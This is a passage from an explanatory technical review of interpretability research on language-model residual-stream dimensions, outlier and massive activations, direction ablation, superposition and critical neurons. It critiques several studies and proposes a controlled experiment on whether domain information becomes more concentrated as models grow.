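The first factor is the stream's average squared component along *u*. The second estimates how much the output changes, in KL divergence, when one nudges the stream along *u*. Suppose direction A has factors of 100 and 0.01, while B has factors of 4 and 1. SliceGPT would delete B because its first factor is smaller, even though B's score is 4 and A's is 1.

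Thrash and colleagues changed Llama-3.2-3B's activations by a fixed amount in different directions. Changes in the directions they had estimated to be more sensitive generally altered the output more. Deleting 10% of the directions lowered the model's score on GSM8K maths problems from 76.6% to 66.0% with SliceGPT and to 69.7% with their method, so even the least important tenth seems to matter for maths. But the sensitivity estimate describes small changes, so, like the gradient shortcut, it could be badly wrong for massive activations.

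### Superposition

A model may also need to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as "this word is an animal". In 2022, Nelson Elhage and others proposed that models do this through superposition, which means storing features along directions that are not quite at right angles.

Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

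- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the stream is (1, 0). A later layer that measures the amount along each direction gets 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a nonlinear function can set the negative values to zero. If A and B are present together, the layer gets only 0.5 for each. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

Features A, B and C all use dimension 1. Zeroing it erases A and reduces the reading for B or C from 1 to 0.75. When a model has more features than dimensions, features have to share dimensions, so we should expect most dimensions to serve several features. Gemma's dimension 987 may be an example, since it stands out in both maths and chemistry.

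The fact that features share dimensions doesn't by itself explain a large accuracy drop. A feature that lies along a random direction in Gemma-2-2B has about 1/2,304 (0.04%) of its squared length on each dimension, so zeroing one dimension barely weakens it. If all features were like this, removing any one dimension would slightly weaken nearly every feature without noticeably damaging any. A critical dimension must therefore either hold much more than its share of some features or hold something else, such as a constant.

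### Removing a direction

To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of the stream that lies along it. If $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

In the earlier example, the vector (2, −1, 4) has an amount of 4.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting 4.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (−0.64, −1, 0.48), which has an amount of zero along that direction. Setting dimension 3 to zero left an amount of 1.2. If $\hat v$ lies along a single dimension, the formula gives ordinary zero ablation.

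Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this method on Llama-3.3-70B. The model received requests that conflicted mildly with the values it was trained to have, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. It answered some and met others with a clarifying question. The experiment had four steps:

1. Record the activations at layer 40 on the last token of each of 50 prompts, just before the model starts to answer.
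2. Average them separately for the prompts that led to a clarifying question and those that didn't, and subtract one average from the other to get the direction.
3. Remove the direction at all 80 layers while the model responds to 50 other prompts.
4. Swap the two sets of prompts and repeat.

The table shows how many of the 50 responses were clarifying questions.

| Test set | Intact | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
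|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 prompts | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 prompts | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first test, removing the fitted direction stopped the model from asking a clarifying question on 14 prompts and caused it to ask one on 2. In the second test, removal stopped the question on 18 prompts and caused none. The two halves of the data gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Adding the direction raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86% at the highest strength. These results are strong evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, although the model still asked some clarifying questions after the direction was removed.

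The random control is weaker than it looks, because removing a random direction probably changes the stream much less than removing the fitted one. At layer 40 the stream's median length is 12.1, and the model has 8,192 dimensions, so the stream's component along a random direction typically has a size of only about $12.1/\sqrt{8192}=0.13$. The random removals still changed the wording of most responses. A better control would subtract as much along the random direction as the experiment subtracted along the fitted one.

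One could test a subject such as biology in the same way. Subtracting the average activations on maths questions from those on biology questions gives a direction. One could then remove that direction and compare the accuracy drops in the two subjects. This would detect biology information spread over many dimensions, which zeroing dimensions one at a time would miss.

Removing a direction can still disturb a constant. Suppose the biology direction has a weight of 0.1 on dimension 334. On the opening marker, that dimension alone contributes 0.1 × 2,044 = 204 to the amount along the direction. Subtracting it lowers dimension 334 by only 1%, but changes the other dimensions by a combined length of about 203. Resetting the amount to its average for that layer and token position, instead of to zero, would avoid this:

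$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat v-c)\,\hat v$$

Here *c* is the average, taken over questions from both subjects.

### Features as patterns of signs

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) defends using the original axes. It proposes that a dimension's sign carries content and its magnitude carries confidence, and that a feature is a set of dimensions whose signs follow a consistent pattern. For example, animal words might tend to be positive in dimensions 47 and 512 and negative in dimension 203. One can then detect the feature by counting the signs that match the pattern, without training a probe.

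The paper tests four language models. For each of 175 categories, Nalagatla took 50 example words and selected the dimensions whose signs best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. When words were ranked by their number of matching signs, a random member of the category came above a random non-member 97% to 99% of the time. With the best single dimension alone, this happened 77% to 84% of the time on average.

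Another experiment replaced every activation in the final vector with +1 or −1, according to its sign, before the final matrix converted the vector into vocabulary scores. The table shows how often the intact model's top-ranked next token still ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five.

| Model | First, signs only | Top five, signs only | Top five, only the 800 largest dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
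| Qwen-3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the signs reduced every figure to zero. Signs clearly hold a lot of information, but this doesn't show that the trained axes are special. The cosine similarity between a vector and its signs is the average size of its entries divided by their root mean square. For entries that follow a bell curve, this is

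$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$$

A random rotation makes the entries follow roughly that curve, so the signs of a randomly rotated vector would still point in much the same direction as the vector itself, and many predictions would probably stay the same. Nalagatla didn't test a randomly rotated basis, the comparison most needed for the argument.

The paper also reports that the signs of any two dimensions are almost independent, sharing less than 0.006 bits of information on average, out of a maximum of 1. Nalagatla compares this with 0.045 to 0.095 bits in tiny networks that squeeze their features into five dimensions, and suggests that real models don't need superposition in the same way. But one of the paper's own 20-dimensional networks stored 22 features while its dimensions shared only 0.005 bits, so superposition can evidently occur even when dimensions are as independent as those in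 real models.

### Flipping the signs

The causal test reversed the signs of a feature's dimensions at a late layer, keeping their magnitudes, and measured the change in the scores of words in the feature's category. The table averages the changes over five categories: animals, numbers, colours, food and countries.

| Model | Feature's signs reversed | Signs forced to match the feature | Same number of random signs reversed |
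|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | −11.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −21.8 | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

The effect was clear in 18 of the 20 cases, but absent or weak for animals in Mistral-7B and countries in Qwen-3-32B. Reversing a different feature's dimensions, excluding any the two features shared, had about as little effect as reversing random ones, so the intervention seems specific to the category.

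The middle column is a poor control for the size of the change. As Nalagatla acknowledges, most of the important signs already match the feature, so forcing them to match barely changes the stream. The random reversals are a fairer comparison, though they may also change the stream less if the feature's dimensions have larger activations than average.

Reversing one dimension or a small group had no effect. The effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 dimensions were reversed, as one would also expect if the feature were a direction. A pattern of 500 signs corresponds to a direction with a weight of $\pm1/\sqrt{500}$ on each of those dimensions. If their activations are equally large and all match the pattern, reversing one lowers the amount along the direction by only 0.4%, while reversing all 500 changes its sign and keeps its size.

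The dispute over axes therefore makes little difference to single-dimension ablation. Whether "animal" is a sign pattern or a direction, it involves hundreds of dimensions, so removing one should barely affect it. If knowledge of biology is stored in a similar way, losing that knowledge can't explain why Qwen-3-8B collapses when a single dimension is zeroed. That dimension more likely carries a constant or a signal about the format of the test.

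### One index at every layer

Roh and colleagues zeroed the same index at every layer, which makes most sense if a dimension has the same function throughout the model. Massive activations do stay in the same dimensions across layers, for example through most of Llama-2-7B.

Other features may move. Nalagatla compared the sets of dimensions that represent a category at different layers using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of dimensions in both sets by the number in either. For layers that are not next to each other, the average was 0.042. Two sets of 200 dimensions that share 16 would have this value:

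$$\frac{16}{200+200-16}\approx0.042$$

Two random sets of 200 from a stream of 2,560 would also share about 16, and Nalagatla describes the overlap as chance-level. But the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. In Qwen-3.5-4B, between 18 and 110 dimensions per category pass the paper's usual threshold, depending on the layer. Random sets of 40 and 65 would have an index of only about 0.01. If the comparison used sets of this size, some of the pattern carries over between layers.

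The threshold could also exaggerate the movement, because a dimension that scores 0.76 at one layer and 0.74 at another drops out of the set even though its score has hardly changed. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so we would expect some continuity. However, Ashkboos and colleagues met a similar problem when they developed SliceGPT. They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but the activations at different blocks were not aligned, so they had to give each block its own.

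If features do move, zeroing index *j* everywhere removes a small part of one feature at layer 5 and of an unrelated one at layer 20. The accuracy drop then measures the combined effect of several unrelated changes. The test also favours dimensions with the same role at every layer, such as those that hold constants, over dimensions that matter to a subject at only a few layers. Jalal-Kamali's experiment similarly relies on a direction having the same role at every layer, because it removed the layer-40 direction at all 80 layers.

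Removing a dimension at only one layer has the opposite weakness, because later layers can repair the damage. In Qwen-3-32B, the categories were about equally detectable at layers 48 and 60, but reversing signs had an effect only at layer 60. Zeroing a dimension over a moving window of, say, five layers would show where the model needs it. If a feature's direction changes between layers, one could fit a separate direction at each layer and remove them all together.

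### Models trained without outlier dimensions

If Adam's dependence on the axes is why strong signals settle on single dimensions, a different optimiser could produce a model that has critical directions but no critical dimensions. Muon is the most widely used candidate. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole, splitting it into two rotations and a set of sizes, and discards the sizes:

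$$G=U\Sigma V^\top\;\longrightarrow\;UV^\top$$

Rotating the gradient to $QG$ changes the step to $QUV^\top$, which is the same step in the new coordinates. For the earlier gradient of (3, 4), written as a single-row matrix, Muon moves along (0.6, 0.8) whichever axes we use, whereas Adam's step changed with the axes. *MALT* (2026) uses the same comparison to explain why a change of axes helps Adam but doesn't alter Muon's direction.

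The best evidence that the optimiser matters in practice comes from *Beyond Outliers* (2025), which trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with several optimisers. Models trained with Muon consistently had the lowest ratio of the largest activation to the median. But raising the learning rate increased the ratio for every optimiser, so the learning rate matters too. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also attributes outliers that line up with individual dimensions to the optimiser, based on how they develop during training.

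Park and colleagues' outlier-free model is weaker evidence because, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out, Muon's effect has to be separated from that of the architectural changes.

Switching to the Muon optimiser late in training may not remove outlier dimensions that a model already has. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) used Muon for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another, and found that the resulting activations differed only slightly from those of models trained with Adam. On one set of science questions, the Muon model's activations had slightly heavier tails.

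One could test how much the axes matter by training two models that differ only in their optimiser, Adam or Muon, and removing both single dimensions and fitted directions from each. If removing directions did similar damage to both models but removing single dimensions damaged only the Adam model, the optimiser would be causing the critical dimensions.

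## Is domain information concentrated in few dimensions in larger models?

Roh and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-2B-IT, which is small by current standards. They also looked at the nine-billion-parameter version and concluded that domain-specific information stays concentrated as models grow. Their evidence doesn't test this directly, partly because "concentrated" can mean three different things:

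- A few dimensions hold most of the total activation size.
- Removing a few dimensions does most of the damage.
- A classifier can read the subject, or the right answer, from a few dimensions.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. OPT-13B's outliers are enormous, but removing them from its last layer does almost no harm. A constant value can also be essential to a model even if it gives a classifier no information about the question.

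### Measuring each kind of concentration

| What may be concentrated | Measure |
|---|---|
| Activation size | Top-*k* share: the sum of the *k* largest magnitude scores, divided by the sum of all of them |
| Activation size | Participation ratio: roughly how many equally large dimensions would be as spread out as the real ones |
| Damage | The number of dimensions whose removal lowers accuracy by at least a stated amount |
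| Readable information | The accuracy of a probe that sees only *k* dimensions |

If $s_j$ is the magnitude score of dimension *j*, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j s_j\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Four dimensions that each score 5 have a ratio of 4. If one scores 10 and the others 0, the ratio is 1. Scores of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9.

For high school biology, Roh and colleagues published enough numbers to calculate the top-*k* shares. Gemma-2-2B-IT's 2,304 dimensions have an average score of 1.17, so their scores add up to about 2,696.

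| Highest-scoring dimensions | Average score | Share of the total | Share if all dimensions were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.16 | 4.3% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 28.47 | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 5.96 | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 2.31 | 42.8% | 21.7% |

Dimension 334 has about 100 times the share of total activation size it would have if all dimensions were equal, but more than half of the total lies outside the top 500 dimensions. By this measure, activation size is very uneven but not concentrated in a few dimensions.

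The participation ratio gives a less stable answer. The published figures omit most of the individual scores but imply a ratio between about 310 and 360. Excluding dimension 334 raises it to between 700 and 930. If dimension 334 is included and the scores are squared first, to measure each dimension's share of the vector's squared length, the ratio falls to between two and three, because dimension 334 then accounts for about 60% of the total. The same model can therefore seem to use hundreds of dimensions or fewer than three, so comparisons between models need to use the same formula.

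Top-*k* shares don't work for damage because accuracy drops don't add up to a meaningful total. In Qwen-3-8B, the separate drops for the two most damaging dimensions sum to 85.96 points, more than the 73.30 points the intact model scores. Counting the dimensions whose accuracy drop is above a threshold makes more sense.

The number of dimensions that appear important depends heavily on the threshold. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, an average of twelve dimensions per subject reach a 4-point drop in accuracy, but with only 50 questions per subject, chance alone could produce about ten. Raising the threshold to 10 points reduces the count to one in Gemma and between two and four in Qwen. A fair comparison should also account for each model's accuracy above guessing, since a 4-point drop is 13% of that margin for Gemma but only 8% for Qwen.

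To measure readable information, one would train a probe on the activations of *k* dimensions, test it on new questions, and see how quickly its accuracy approaches that of a probe trained on all dimensions as *k* increases. The chosen dimensions should also do better than *k* random ones, because a random selection might work almost as well if the same information is spread over many dimensions.

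Roh and colleagues used t-SNE instead of training such a probe. This method draws similar vectors close together on a flat map, and they applied it to Gemma's activations for 14 high school subjects. The subjects formed separate clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19. They made the map from all 2,304 dimensions, so it doesn't show that a few would be enough. Each prompt also names its subject, which could account for much of the separation.

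### The evidence from Gemma-2-9B

Roh and colleagues ranked Gemma-2-9B-IT's 3,584 dimensions by magnitude and looked at the 100 tokens that most strongly activated each of several dimensions, as they had for the smaller model. They did the same for Llama-3.1-8B-IT.

| Model | Dimension | Rank | Highest tokens in that subject | Highest tokens in the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3033 | 8th in biology | 64% biology terms | 51% general words, 18% variables |
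| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2685 | 10th in maths | 73% numbers | 55% general words |
| Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 3516 | 13th in biology | 33% biology terms | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 1298 | 14th in maths | 42% numbers, 19% grammar | not reported |

They also describe Gemma's dimension 79, which has high values on words such as "lymphocytes", and dimension 1132, which has high values on numbers inside formulas. In Llama, dimension 4055 ranks fifth in both biology and maths. It has high values on the names of the subjects, much like dimension 334 in the smaller Gemma.

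So dimensions with recognisable patterns also occur in larger models. But describing four dimensions out of 3,584 doesn't show that information is concentrated in them, because the other 3,580 might hold just as much information about biology in patterns that are harder to recognise. Roh and colleagues don't report top-*k* shares for the larger model and didn't remove its dimensions one at a time, so they provide no measure of concentration to compare with the 2B model's.

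The steering results don't show that domain information is concentrated in a few dimensions either. Adding the steering vector to selected dimensions raised Gemma-2-9B-IT's accuracy by 1.40 points on average, while adding it to every dimension lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. Selective steering did better in 32 subjects, worse in 6 and equally well in 19. But as in the smaller model, five times as many settings were tried for selective steering, and the best was kept. One subject, moral scenarios, rose from 32% to 48% and accounts for a fifth of the total gain. The selection could also include up to 500 dimensions, or 14% of the stream, which is more than a few.

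For Qwen-3-8B, Roh and colleagues removed every dimension, and the damage was more concentrated than in Gemma-2-2B. But Qwen comes from another company and differs in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Outlier dimensions grew with early models

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of outlier dimensions and model size in *LLM.int8()*. They wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 16-bit ones. If the largest absolute value is 3, the simplest method divides the range from −3 to 3 into 254 equal steps of about 0.024. If a single outlier raises the largest value to 60, each step grows to about 0.47, and values between about −0.24 and 0.24 are rounded to zero.

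LLM.int8() (Dettmers et al., 2022) examined models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens. In smaller models, these very large values appeared in about a quarter of the layers. At around 6.7 billion parameters, they appeared in every layer and affected 75% of token positions. At that size, a sequence contained about 150,000 very large values, all in six dimensions.

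Compressing the 13-billion-parameter model with simple 8-bit conversion raised its perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, making it worse than the converted 6.7-billion-parameter model. A more refined version of the method, with the outlier dimensions kept in 16 bits, brought perplexity back to 12.45.

Dettmers and colleagues also set the outlier dimensions to zero. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, and the largest attention weights lost more than 20% of their total. Removing the same number of random dimensions raised perplexity by about 0.1%. In these models, then, a few dimensions had unusually large values, and removing them did far more damage than removing random ones. Because the values in the random dimensions were much smaller, the comparison doesn't show whether removing the outliers did more damage than an equally large change elsewhere would have.

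Size may not directly cause the jump in outliers at 6.7 billion parameters. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, the outliers spread smoothly as the models got better at predicting text. Larger models usually predict better, so the effects of size and prediction quality are hard to separate.

Architecture also affects how concentrated activations are. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers help a model rescale its other features through softmax and RMSNorm. Removing the outliers without a substitute harms the model, but adding gates that rescale features directly can shrink them while maintaining or improving performance. A large model with such gates could therefore have much less concentrated activations than a small model without them.

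### Collapse after losing three neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports the widest comparison of sizes, covering 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It looks for the smallest group of "neurons" whose removal ruins a model:

1. Give the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors 100 times, and record how much each neuron's activation changes on average.
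3. Rank the neurons by this change.
4. Set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on.
5. Stop when perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold.

In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, the search stopped at three neurons. The researchers then asked the model for the capital of France. With one neuron masked, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%. With two masked, the probability fell to 46%, but "Paris" was still the top answer. With all three masked, it fell to 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

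In two smaller models, the researchers tested every combination of the four neurons the search selected. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

A search that removed one neuron at a time would have missed all of these neurons, because no single removal does enough damage to mark a neuron as critical in these models. Removing just four together, however, destroys the models' performance.

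Normalisation could produce an abrupt change like this. Suppose a vector has four activations of 1,000 and a thousand activations of 1. Deleting three of the large ones makes the small values about twice as large after RMSNorm, because the remaining 1,000 keeps the divisor high. Deleting the fourth makes them about 63 times their original normalised size.

The paper rejects this kind of explanation. It reports that the average change in "RMSNorm values" across layers was zero, and that removing the normalisation from one layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse. Neither result seems decisive. The predictions changed, so the vectors that reach the sublayers must have changed too, and the average must miss this. And removing the normalisation from one layer leaves it in place in the others.

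### No clear trend with size

The number of neurons needed to cause a collapse doesn't fall steadily as models grow:

| Family | Number of critical neurons, by model size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B: 4, 3B: 4, 8B: 5, 70B: 7 |
| Gemma | 2B: 9, 7B: 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 3, 1.5B: 11, 3B: 5, 7B: 10, 14B: 4, 32B: 45, 72B: 3 |

In Llama, the number of neurons needed rises slightly with model size, but their share of all neurons falls about tenfold because the larger models have so many more. One could therefore describe the information as less concentrated by count or more concentrated by share. In Qwen2.5, the second-largest model needs the most neurons and the largest ties for the fewest.

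The counts are also upper limits, because the search adds neurons in rank order and a group of 45 could include many that make no difference. Only the two small Llama models underwent the full test of combinations.

The severity varies just as much. Perplexity rises from 7.4 to 101 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and from 10.2 to about 22,400 in the 72-billion-parameter version. (The paper's abstract links a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but its table shows that rise in Gemma-7B. The rise in the 72-billion-parameter model is between three and four orders of magnitude.)

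### These neurons are not residual-stream dimensions

The paper defines a neuron by a layer and an index within that layer. Most of the critical neurons are in down_proj, the matrix that converts the MLP's internal values back into a vector the same length as the residual stream. The paper doesn't match its neurons to residual-stream dimensions.

A down_proj neuron most naturally means one number in this matrix's output. If so, masking it removes what one MLP adds to one dimension. In an 80-layer model, each dimension receives 160 such additions, 80 from MLPs and 80 from attention. Masking one neuron leaves the other 159 in place, while Roh and colleagues' method removes the dimension at every layer. Three critical neurons could write to three dimensions at one layer, or to the same dimension at three layers. If a neuron is instead one of the matrix's inputs, it can affect every dimension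 at once.

The total number of neurons is also unclear. The paper reports more than 1.1 billion for Qwen2.5-72B, but the matrices in that model's 80 layers output a total of only about 6.9 million numbers per token. The larger figure may count each token position separately, and it probably makes the critical neurons look more than 100 times rarer than they are.

### Why a general collapse says nothing about domains

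The researchers masked the critical neurons that the search had found in three models with about 70 billion parameters, then ran seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, coding, maths, short factual questions and following instructions. Every score fell to zero. When asked for 2 + 2, two of the models produced only backslashes, and the third produced a jumble of symbols.

A model that answers every question with backslashes fails biology and law tests equally, even if it still contains information about both subjects. Several of the tests also required only a coherent reply. The coding test counted answers that contained code, whether or not the code worked, and one maths test counted signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as the word "therefore". Scores of zero on these tests show that the models could no longer write properly. The results would show a loss of domain information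 only if the models failed in one subject and still did well in another.

The search also selected the same three neurons in the DeepSeek model whether the text was about polar bears, the stock market or Albert Einstein, and it did so in five languages. These neurons therefore probably don't hold knowledge of a particular subject.

A further experiment suggests that the models need large, constant activations from these neurons. The researchers multiplied the critical activations by different factors instead of only setting them to zero. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

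| Critical activations multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek's 70B Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing an activation's sign changes it by twice as much as setting it to zero, but here it did far less damage. RMSNorm's divisor depends on the squares of the activations, so −1,000 keeps it as high as 1,000 does. Reversing the sign still raised perplexity several-fold, but most of the collapse from zeroing seems to come from losing the activation's magnitude.

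One result in the paper fits this account less well. Ranking neurons by activation size didn't find the critical groups, and masking the top 1,000 neurons in that ranking raised perplexity much less. The ranking may have favoured neurons with large activations on many tokens over neurons with a huge activation on one, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Specialisation in larger and mixture-of-experts models

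The strongest evidence of domain-specific damage in large models is still Han and colleagues' two-way test on models with up to 123 billion parameters. They removed 0.1% of MLP neurons at a time, which is probably thousands in models of this size. A group that large could be specialised even if no single dimension were specific to anything.

Another place to look for specialisation is in the small MLPs, or experts, of mixture-of-experts models. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six of these models, including several with 30 to 35 billion parameters. They scored neuron *i* of expert *e* by the size of what it adds to the MLP output over all tokens *t*:

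$$I_i^e=\sqrt{\sum_t\left(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right)^2}\;\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the weight the model gives the expert, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is the list of weights that writes the neuron's output to the stream. Unlike Roh and colleagues' magnitude score, this one accounts for the output weights.

The top 6.25% of neurons in each layer were selected for each type of text, such as maths, medicine or code. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected for random selections. This is good evidence that which neurons contribute most depends on the domain.

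The overlap also depended on the task's format. It averaged only 35% when the subject or language stayed the same but the task changed from multiple choice to writing. Roh and colleagues ranked dimensions for the MMLU subjects using only multiple-choice questions, so some of those dimensions might not make the lists if the model had to write its answers.

Zhou and colleagues chose how many neurons to select, so their overlaps show that domains use different neurons but don't show how many each domain needs. Their pruning results suggest that each domain needs many. If a few neurons accounted for nearly all of the models' performance, removing the least important 25% should barely affect it, but doing so reduced average performance by 2% to 9%.

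*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tests the removal of whole experts from OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters that uses eight experts per token in each layer. Removing the seven with the highest weights of those eight raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.08 at five of the six layers tested, and by 0.43 at the last layer. The damage at the last layer was concentrated in a few tokens. The median rise there was below 0.02, but the worst-affected 5% of tokens had rises of at least 2.6. An average over a whole benchmark would not show this difference between tokens.

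*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) comes closer to testing specific knowledge. It uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others to find the experts involved in each answer. For 69 of 381 questions, removing those experts from GLM-4.5-Air left it unable to answer in any language. Removing experts chosen for a different question did only slightly more damage than removing random ones, so the effect was fairly specific to the question. But each expert is an MLP that writes to every dimension of the residual stream, so this result is weak evidence about how many dimensions hold the answer.

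### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Testing whether domain information becomes more concentrated with size would require comparing several models from one family on the same questions. Gemma 2 is a reasonable choice because it comes in three sizes, with 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 dimensions. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the largest from scratch. The Pythia models would allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same text in the same order, but they do little better than guessing on MMLU, so the test would need easier questions.

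The experiment could run as follows:

1. Remove the subject names from the prompts, and split the questions for each subject into two halves.
2. On one half, rank each model's dimensions by magnitude, then test the top few hundred by replacing each with its average over all subjects. Use a separate average for each layer and token position, so that constants survive.
3. On the other half, replace the ten most damaging dimensions for a subject together, which would catch dimensions that can stand in for one another.
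4. Repeat step 3 with dimensions chosen for other subjects, and with random changes of the same size.
5. Train probes on 1, 10, 100 and 500 dimensions to identify the subject and, separately, the right answer.
6. Divide each accuracy drop by the model's intact accuracy above guessing.

Ten dimensions are a smaller share of a larger model's residual stream, so the researchers should also compare equal shares. Ten of 2,304 dimensions is the same share as about 16 of 3,584 or 20 of 4,608.

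If concentration persists with size, removing a subject's own ten dimensions should reduce each model's accuracy in that subject by a similar share, and reduce its accuracy in other subjects much less. If the reduction is smaller in larger models while probes that use all the dimensions do as well as before, the information is still there but spread over more dimensions. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation would show how much of the apparent concentration comes from constant offsets in the activations.

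The test wouldn't need an enormous number of questions to measure the average effect. With 50 questions in each of 57 subjects, and removal changing 5% of the answers, the standard error of the average drop would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{2{,}850}}\approx0.4\text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference between two models would be about 0.6 points, so the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.7 points. Measuring the effect in a single subject would take far more questions.
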